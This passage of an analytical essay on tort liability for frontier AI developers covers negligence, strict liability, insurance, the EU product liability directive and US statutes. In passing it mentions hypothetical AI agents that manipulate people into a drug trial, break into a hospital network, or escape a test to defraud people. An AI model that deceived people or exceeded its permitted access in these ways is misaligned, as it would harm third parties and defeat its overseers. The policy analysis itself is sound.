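A company that investigates a danger usually has to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Negligence law tells it to make that comparison, but jurors may dislike seeing it on paper. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people who had been badly burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, partly, according to Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, because the company had compared the cost of burn injuries with the cost of changing the design. (A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.)

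In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested whether such analyses make jurors harsher. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service each considered a car accident. The scenarios varied in whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. Even a sound analysis of the kind government agencies use did not protect the company.

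Viscusi found that awards were even larger against companies that put a higher value on human life. A higher value should count in a company's favour, because it leads the company to spend more on safety, but it also gives jurors a larger number to start from when they choose a penalty.

Viscusi (2002) found in one experiment that mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the awards depended on how the lawyers presented the analysis. In a second experiment, participants did not follow a set of model instructions about punitive damages. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi also found that jurors made especially large errors about negligence when the accident was unlikely but the loss was huge. A dispute about an AI catastrophe would have both features. State judges were less prone to such errors.

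One limit of these experiments is that participants answered individually, whereas real jurors discuss a case together. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the main result unsurprising after the public anger at Ford, which had rejected an $11 safety change to its Pinto car on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. Perhaps jurors were punishing companies for knowingly leaving a danger in place, not for having studied it. If so, a developer that fixes the faults it finds has much less to fear than one that puts a price on them and does nothing.

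General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) attributes the company's failure to think systematically about safety to the way courts had treated earlier risk analyses. This explanation is plausible but hard to verify, since a company can neglect safety for many reasons, and it concerns only one company. A developer that stopped analysing risks because of these cases would also be taking a risk, because the Roundup juries punished Monsanto after hearing evidence that it had avoided finding out about the risks of its product.

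### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of liability stops growing once a disaster would bankrupt it. In Ramakrishnan's example of three safety programmes against a $200 billion disaster, the comprehensive programme was well worth an extra $150 million because it cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which reduced the expected harm by $800 million. But under strict liability, a developer with only $5 billion to lose would save just $20 million in expected damages (0.4% of $5 billion), less than the programme's extra cost.

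Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a developer that would be ruined by a disaster more reason to be careful than strict liability does. Under strict liability, extra care only lowers the developer's chance of ruin. Under negligence, it might also spare the developer liability if a disaster happens, because a jury could find that it had been careful enough. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one and $5 trillion with the other. Strict liability gives the company no reason to prefer the smaller disaster, since either would take everything it has. Negligence gives it a reason, because the more dangerous release would be harder to defend to a jury.

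His argument is right but, on his own figures, incomplete. The next table adds the price of each programme to the damages a $5 billion developer would expect to pay, assuming courts make no mistakes.

| Safety programme | Strict liability | Negligence, if the advanced programme is enough | Negligence, if the comprehensive programme is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
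| Basic | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would buy only the basic programme. Under negligence, it would buy the advanced one if a court would accept that as reasonable care. If the court would insist on the comprehensive programme, the stricter standard would make the developer less safe, because risking bankruptcy would cost it less than complying and it would again buy only the basic programme.

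Some frontier developers are worth far more than $5 billion. In this example, a company with more than $37.5 billion to lose would buy the comprehensive programme even under strict liability. But even that company would face the same problem if the possible disaster were large enough. Smaller companies that catch up with today's most capable models would face it too.

Liability can even make a company more reckless after a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has caused $20 billion of harm and expects to lose in court in two years. It might rush out a dangerous new model that has a small chance of earning enough to pay the damages. If the model causes a second disaster, the shareholders lose nothing more, because they already expected to lose everything. Economists call this a "gamble for resurrection". Ramakrishnan thinks negligence may reduce the temptation, since the company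 could still win the first case and wouldn't want the jury to hear about new recklessness. He still finds the prospect alarming in an industry where companies are already racing each other.

Tort law gives a developer no reason to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The developer's managers would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but only if they believe the danger is real. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that liability alone is a weak incentive even against lesser catastrophes. He says the costs are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

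Liability may still reduce these risks indirectly. If a developer limits which networks its agents can reach because it fears lawsuits from hospitals, those limits also make it harder for an agent to do something much worse. This helps only where the same precaution reduces both dangers.

### What disagreement adds

When experts disagree, a company can spend money on prolonging the disagreement as well as on safety. Cigarette makers funded research partly to keep the link between smoking and cancer looking uncertain. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that when a lot of money is at stake, we should expect companies to resist producing evidence against themselves and to pay to discredit public research that suggests they are causing harm. In the testing example above, a developer whose victims had a 40% chance of proving their case would run the test, at an average cost of $1.5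 million. If it could create enough doubt about the science to reduce that chance to 20%, it could skip the test and pay an average of only $1 million.

Disagreement about a risk can weaken even an honest developer's incentives. In *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, Franzoni compares liability rules when a company and its potential victims sincerely hold different beliefs about a risk. Under strict liability, the company takes the precautions that make sense given its own beliefs, because it expects to pay only for the accidents it thinks will happen. Under negligence, its precautions depend on the victims' beliefs instead.

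This matters because the people who build a technology are unlikely to be the ones who fear it most. In the $5 billion example, suppose the managers agree with sceptics who think every risk is a tenth as large. They would expect to pay $10 million in damages without a safety programme, and $15 million for the basic programme and damages combined. They would therefore buy nothing, even though by the sceptics' own figures the basic programme would prevent $200 million of harm for $10 million. Disagreement and limited assets together can lead a company to skip a precaution that both groups of experts would recommend.

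Negligence avoids some of this by holding the company to a standard it didn't choose. In a laboratory experiment by Pannequin and Ropaul (2015), participants took the right level of precaution under negligence even when they knew the chance of an accident only imprecisely. Strict liability did not produce the same result. But when experts disagree, a developer is also unsure what the standard is, because it can't know which experts a jury will believe.

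In 1986 Richard Craswell, a legal scholar, and John Calfee, an economist, showed that this kind of uncertainty can push a company in either direction. Suppose another month of testing costs $2 million, and the developer would have to pay $20 million if it lost a lawsuit. If the extra month would cut its chance of losing from 40% to 20%, it would reduce expected damages by $4 million, so the developer will keep testing even if most experts think that further tests are pointless. If the month would only cut the chance to 35%, it would reduce expected damages by $1 million, and the developer will stop.

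The effect of liability depends largely on why the standard is unclear. If jurors accept that the danger is real and ask only whether the developer did enough, each extra precaution makes a verdict against it less likely, so the developer has a reason to do more than the law requires. If the verdict depends mainly on whether jurors believe the optimists or the pessimists, extra testing may hardly change the outcome. A developer might then reasonably take only the precautions the optimists recommend and spend the remaining money on a good expert witness.

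Too much caution is also harmful, because a developer that fears mistaken verdicts may withhold useful abilities. Ramakrishnan cites a scholar who credits a law protecting vaccine makers from lawsuits with reviving vaccine research. Liability meant to make AI safer needs to discourage dangerous uses more than useful ones, and that is harder when experts disagree about which uses are dangerous.

### What insurance can and cannot add

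An insurer that covers a developer has to price the risk, and unlike an expert witness, it loses money if the optimists are wrong and its price is too low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways insurers can make their customers safer. They can charge careless companies more, refuse to cover those that skip certain precautions, inspect what companies do, and pay for safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the article.

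Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that no longer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout acknowledges that they sometimes don't. Insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, and some have encouraged companies to complete checklists or hide information instead of reducing risk.

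Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can also make ignorance more attractive. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of being safe and costing $1 million to insure, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and costing $50 million. A developer that doesn't know which it has could buy cover at the average price of $5.9 million. If it investigates first, it may have to pay $50 million. A cautious company might prefer the certain price, even though investigating would show it how to make the agent safer. This is more likely to affect a start-up than a large company, which can more easily absorb the higher price. An insurer could remove much of the incentive to stay ignorant by requiring an investigation before it quotes a price.

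Insurance doesn't solve the problem of limited assets unless the policy is large. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research finding that patients in medical negligence cases typically recovered no more than the doctor's policy covered, and that doctors rarely paid anything themselves. A developer with $5 billion of assets and $1 billion of cover could still leave most of the damages from a $200 billion disaster unpaid.

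Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophes that injure people who aren't the developer's customers. Unlike customers, a stranger such as the hospital patient can't punish a developer for a bad product by taking their business elsewhere. Insurers also have the least experience with these risks, and ordinary policies usually exclude them. Trout would like the few leading developers to share one specialised insurer, preferably one they own together, that covers only catastrophes and knows enough about AI to inspect its members properly. He doesn't expect them to set it up unless the law requires them to buy the cover.

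## Would other liability rules handle expert disagreement better?

People have proposed several legal changes for AI, including requiring insurance, making developers pay for harm even if they had been careful, making carelessness easier to prove, and having a legislature decide in advance what developers must do. These proposals differ in who has to choose between the experts, and when, though none would make the experts agree.

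### Paying for harm without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, the hospital patient would have to prove only that the agent caused her injury. The developer could not defend itself by citing experts who had called the agent safe, because how likely the accident had looked before the release would not matter. The developer could still act on their advice, but it would have to pay damages if they were wrong.

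In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts call such activities abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability, so anyone who engages in them must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. In his view, a company could follow the best available practices and still release something dangerous, and strict liability would give it a reason to wait until those practices improved.

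No company can pay for a disaster larger than its assets, so Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part, some of whom suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Punitive damages would cover the risk the company took by deploying a system that deceives people, because a similar system might have waited and done far more damage.

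The size of the award depends on how many near misses happen for every catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, each near miss should cost the developer $10 billion. Sceptics who expect 100,000 would set the award at $100 million. So the jury no longer has to choose between the experts to decide whether the developer was at fault, but it still has to choose between them to set the award, which could differ a hundredfold.

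In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the interviewer raised this difficulty. Weil agreed that courts would need much better methods for estimating such risks, but he thought regulators would need to know even more, because they have to work out both how large a risk is and what to do about it. That is a good argument against detailed safety rules written in advance, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate any more reliable.

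The interviewer also asked about developers who don't believe in the danger, since a company that thinks a catastrophe will never happen won't worry about paying for one. The answer was compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and require that much cover, and the developer could release the system if it found cover it could afford. This would give an insurer, as a more cautious party, a role in the decision. However, the regulator would have to estimate the worst case, which is what experts disagree about most.

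Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to reduce the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. Limiting the hospital agent to approved networks would probably meet this condition, but a filter that only kept it out of hospitals would not.

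American law would also need to change in ways that may not be possible. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which a careful developer would not have shown. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The Court has let juries consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps the proposal. But an award of $10 billion to a patient with $2 million of injuries would be 5,000 times her compensation, and the Court seems very unlikely to uphold it.

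### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

A court can apply this kind of strict liability only if the judge first finds that the activity is abnormally dangerous. Under the Restatement (Third), the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts consider the activity's value to society.

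Under this test, the experts' disagreement matters again at the start of the case. The hospital patient would have to persuade a judge that a highly significant danger remains even when developers are careful. That could be harder than persuading a jury that one developer had been careless, because a sceptic could testify that proper testing makes agents safe enough. This testimony would help the developer here, although in a negligence case it would help the patient if the developer had skipped the tests.

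Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face shows why advanced AI should be labeled ultrahazardous. The companies themselves say that models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. He concedes that courts have traditionally applied the label to activities that threaten physical injury and property damage, rather than data theft. The incident is also weaker evidence than he suggests. The label depends on the danger that remains despite reasonable care, but the attack may show what happens without such care, because OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test.

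Ramakrishnan sees two more obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. And as more companies build models with dangerous abilities, it will become harder to call the activity uncommon.

A legislature could avoid these problems by applying the label itself. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill, meaning a draft for legislators to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm above any of these thresholds, in one event or over 12 months:

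- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The rule would apply only after a catastrophe, so nobody would have to decide beforehand which experts were right. A developer could never defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly. California's AB 316 rules out a narrower version of that argument. Foreseeability would still matter for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because its strict liability would last five years and cover only catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable.

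The bill would help the hospital patient only if the outage counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill also applies to disasters so large that the developer may be unable to pay the damages, and strict liability gives the weakest incentive to be careful in those cases.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm a model does, although other people receive many of its benefits. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it might make the chatbot refuse far too often. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI that benefit other people. But a general subsidy would not reduce the liability from answering questions about doses, so the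 developer would still have the same reason to refuse them.

Drawing the boundary is difficult too. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack power grids by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. They differ in how much danger each creates and how strong the reasons for releasing it are. A court drawing this boundary would therefore ask much the same questions as in a negligence case.

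Other scholars also reject a single rule. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against applying strict liability to all AI, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence for some AI harms and strict or products liability for others. That seems sensible, but strict products liability does not always avoid the question of whether a risk was knowable. The California court in *Anderson* allowed the defence that a risk was unknowable, although the New Jersey court in *Beshada* had refused to consider it.

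### Letting jurors infer carelessness from what the model did

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence and make carelessness easier to prove. Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some accidents. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a flour dealer's window onto a man in the street. The man didn't have to show what the dealer's workers had done wrong, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows when people are careful. Many American states have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction.

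Under his malfunction rule, a plaintiff who showed that an AI model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could reach the jury without any other evidence of carelessness. He suggests two ways to define a malfunction, which courts could also combine:

- The model acted much as a person would, and its behaviour would have been a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person had done it.
- The model violated a clear expectation of safety held by its user or by other people.

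A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself would meet both definitions, while a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would probably meet neither. The hospital agent probably malfunctioned, since a person who knowingly broke into a hospital's network and shut it down would commit a crime.

The rule would help the patient most if she couldn't find or afford an expert. She would not have to prove how often such agents stray, because everyone would know that this one had. The developer could still call witnesses to testify that it had been careful, and the jury could believe them. Under a stronger version that he also considers, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care, so it would lose if the jury couldn't decide between the experts.

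The inference is weaker for AI than for barrels. It depends on the accident being of a kind that carelessness usually causes. If experts testify that even the most careful developers can't stop agents from straying occasionally, then the fact that this agent strayed is only weak evidence that its developer was careless. The patient could reply that a careful company would not have released such an agent or would have restricted what it could reach, but she would then need evidence about those choices. The rule would therefore let her reach a jury, but it would not settle the experts' disagreement.

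The rule is only a proposal, but it builds on doctrines that judges already use, so a court could adopt it without new legislation.

### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

Europe already has strict liability for defective products, and Directive 2024/2853 explicitly extends it to software. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the European Union's market after 9 December 2026. It covers AI systems, including those that run on the developer's own servers, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

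If the hospital patient were injured in the EU, she could sue even though she had never bought or used the agent. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect injured her, but she would not have to prove carelessness. A court would presume a defect if the agent had obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, which is close to the malfunction rule described above. It could also presume a defect if the technology made proof excessively difficult and she had shown that a defect was likely.

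Expert disagreement matters mainly to one of the developer's defences. The developer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time is when the developer put the agent on the market, or any later period when it still controlled the agent. Research published after release could therefore defeat the defence if the developer was still running or updating the agent. EU countries can remove the defence in some circumstances.

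The leading case on the equivalent defence in the 1985 directive is *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain had written the defence into its own law by asking what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that it knew as much as its competitors.

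Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, thought that the state of scientific knowledge meant the most advanced level research had reached, not what most scientists believed. In his view, even one isolated scientific opinion that a product might be dangerous would make the risk foreseeable and deprive the manufacturer of the defence, because such opinions have sometimes become the accepted view. He added that the opinion had to be accessible, and contrasted an article in an international English-language journal with one in Chinese that had never circulated outside Manchuria.

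The Court of Justice agreed that the test was objective and included the most advanced knowledge, whatever the industry's usual practice, and that the knowledge must have been accessible when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. But it did not repeat the remark about an isolated opinion. It ruled for Britain because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the wording incorrectly. The new directive's preamble also refers to the most advanced accessible knowledge.

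If courts follow Tesauro, the developer in the hospital case would lose this defence once a single credible researcher published a warning that such agents could damage outside networks. But in an ordinary English negligence claim such as *White*, warnings from a few cautious experts might not be enough.

His view has limits, though. The warning would have to reveal something about the defect, and a general prediction that AI will end badly does not reveal that a particular kind of agent strays into other people's networks. The patient must also prove that the agent was defective before the defence matters, and experts could disagree about whether it was.

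An English case suggests how the defence would apply to behaviour that developers know about but can't prevent. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for much of the period they had no test for it. The judge held that the defence does not apply once a risk is known, even if nobody can tell which items are dangerous. An AI developer that knows its agent sometimes goes wrong, but can't predict when, is in much the same position.

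### Statutes that set the standard in advance

A legislature can also decide, before anyone is hurt, what developers must do. A jury then has less to decide, because the legislature has already set the requirements despite the experts' disagreement. American legislators have passed two such laws for frontier developers and are considering several others.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a negligence claim |
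|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | A violation can be strong evidence of carelessness, but compliance is not a complete defence |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 | Much the same |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Bill, not passed | Would add a federal claim based on products liability |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Bill, not passed | Would block some claims when a professional had used the AI system |
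| Great American AI Act (US House) | Draft released in June 2026, not law | Would suspend some state AI laws for three years |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Both laws describe the dangers concretely. As Ramakrishnan notes, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A developer that has to plan for such behaviour will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, even if some experts are sceptical.

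Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat a defendant's violation of a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can try to rebut. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published plan, so skipping a promised safety test could break the law. Failing to follow voluntary guidelines is weaker evidence of negligence and does not prove it.

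These rules would give the hospital patient only limited help. SB 53 addresses catastrophes far larger than the outage, so the developer could argue that the legislature was not trying to prevent an injury to one patient. If the developer's only violation was failing to publish its plan or report an incident, the patient would have to show that obeying the law would have prevented the outage.

Complying with a statute usually helps a defendant but doesn't protect it completely, because courts tend to treat legal requirements as a minimum. SB 53 mostly lets each developer choose its own precautions, so a developer that published a weak plan and followed it would comply without showing that the plan was reasonable.

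The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court under principles taken from products liability. The bill would settle whether AI is a product, but it would do less to settle the experts' disagreement. In modern products liability, claims about a product's design or warnings are close to negligence claims, so the experts would argue about much the same things.

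### Safe harbours and shields

Some proposals would protect developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one and undergo yearly audits. In return, they would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose this safe harbour if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

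Ball thinks that foreseeability is the wrong test for misuse. Almost everything people do depends on intelligence, so it is hard to say which misuses the maker of an intelligent machine could not foresee. He imagines a world of apes where someone discovers a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the seller had to pay for everything that drinkers later did with their intelligence, people would soon stop selling the water.

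This is a fair warning against describing the foreseeable harm too broadly. But courts can already limit liability for other people's crimes, for example by finding that the seller owed no duty. The seller in his story also can't control what the water does, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can watch for dangerous users.

His proposal would have certifying organisations, rather than juries, choose between experts. They would choose before the accident, and so without hindsight. He wants several organisations to compete, partly so that they can try different approaches, but a developer might then join whichever one employed the most optimistic experts. He tries to prevent this by letting the government withdraw the licence of an organisation that behaves negligently. That would work against an organisation that ignored obvious violations, but less well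 against one that had sincerely sided with the sceptics.

Certification would not block the hospital patient's claim, because nobody misused the agent. Ball accepts that a developer could face liability if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have set up a similar certification system, but it did not become law.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI system to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of how the system works and how it performed in tests. These details are meant to help the professional decide whether to trust the system. But a developer could meet this requirement without acting on what it publishes, so it could disclose a disputed danger and leave everyone else to deal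 with it.

### Would a federal law override the states?

Congress can override state law, including negligence law, through what lawyers call pre-emption. Monsanto won *Durnell* on this ground, but Congress has not yet done anything similar for AI developers.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to create a national AI policy. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise in Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of such a compromise, the Great American AI Act. It would place a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

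Those words probably would not block the hospital patient's claim, because negligence law applies to everybody and does not regulate AI specifically. They could well block SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and perhaps a state law based on the Future of Life Institute's bill. If so, plaintiffs could not use violations of those laws as evidence. A developer might also argue that a jury regulates AI development whenever it decides how much testing was enough, so much would depend on the final wording.

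One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft's safety rules the best anyone has proposed at the federal level, but thinks its sweeping pre-emption would make it harmful overall. In July, members of both parties introduced a separate bill, drawn from the draft, that would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

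Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, although a federal standard could follow.

### Penalties for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan is more concerned that liability discourages developers from looking for risks. He suggests four ways in which a legislature could increase what a developer pays after it loses a case:

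- It would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or at least taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would pay extra damages if it had not employed competent independent experts to investigate that kind of risk regularly.
- If the harm was catastrophic and the developer had employed no such experts, its directors and senior managers would have to pay compensation themselves.
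- If the harm was catastrophic, the developer and its managers could face further penalties for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the harm.

The last proposal avoids some of the argument between experts, because it is easier to find out whether another company used a precaution than whether a reasonable company would have. The plaintiff would still have to show that the precaution might well have worked. The proposal could also delay new safeguards, because developers might agree to adopt them slowly if each knew that adopting one would expose the others to penalties.

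Extra damages could help in the testing example from the discussion of incentives. The developer expected $5 million of injuries if it didn't test, and testing would cost $1.5 million on average. If victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time, the developer would skip the test, because it would then pay an average of $1.25 million in damages. Doubling the damages for developers that had not investigated would raise that average to $2.5 million, so the developer would run the test.

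But the developer pays the extra damages only if it loses. If victims could prove their case 10% of the time, skipping the test would cost $1 million on average even with double damages, and the developer would still skip it. The penalty is weakest when the missing research would have been most useful, because victims are most likely to struggle to prove their case when outside experts disagree and only the developer could have produced better evidence.

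For similar reasons, Ramakrishnan thinks that no change to the liability rules will be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that tort law should come first. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous abilities were emerging. He now wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they are doing so before anyone is hurt.

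Weil doubts that Congress or regulators know enough to write rules that would make AI safe. This objection is stronger against rules requiring particular precautions than against a duty to investigate. A regulator could require three months of testing on outside networks, or an independent check of the results, without knowing whether the sceptics are right about AI agents. If the agent strayed during those tests, the sceptics would have to explain why, and the developer would have to decide what to do before the patient was hurt.
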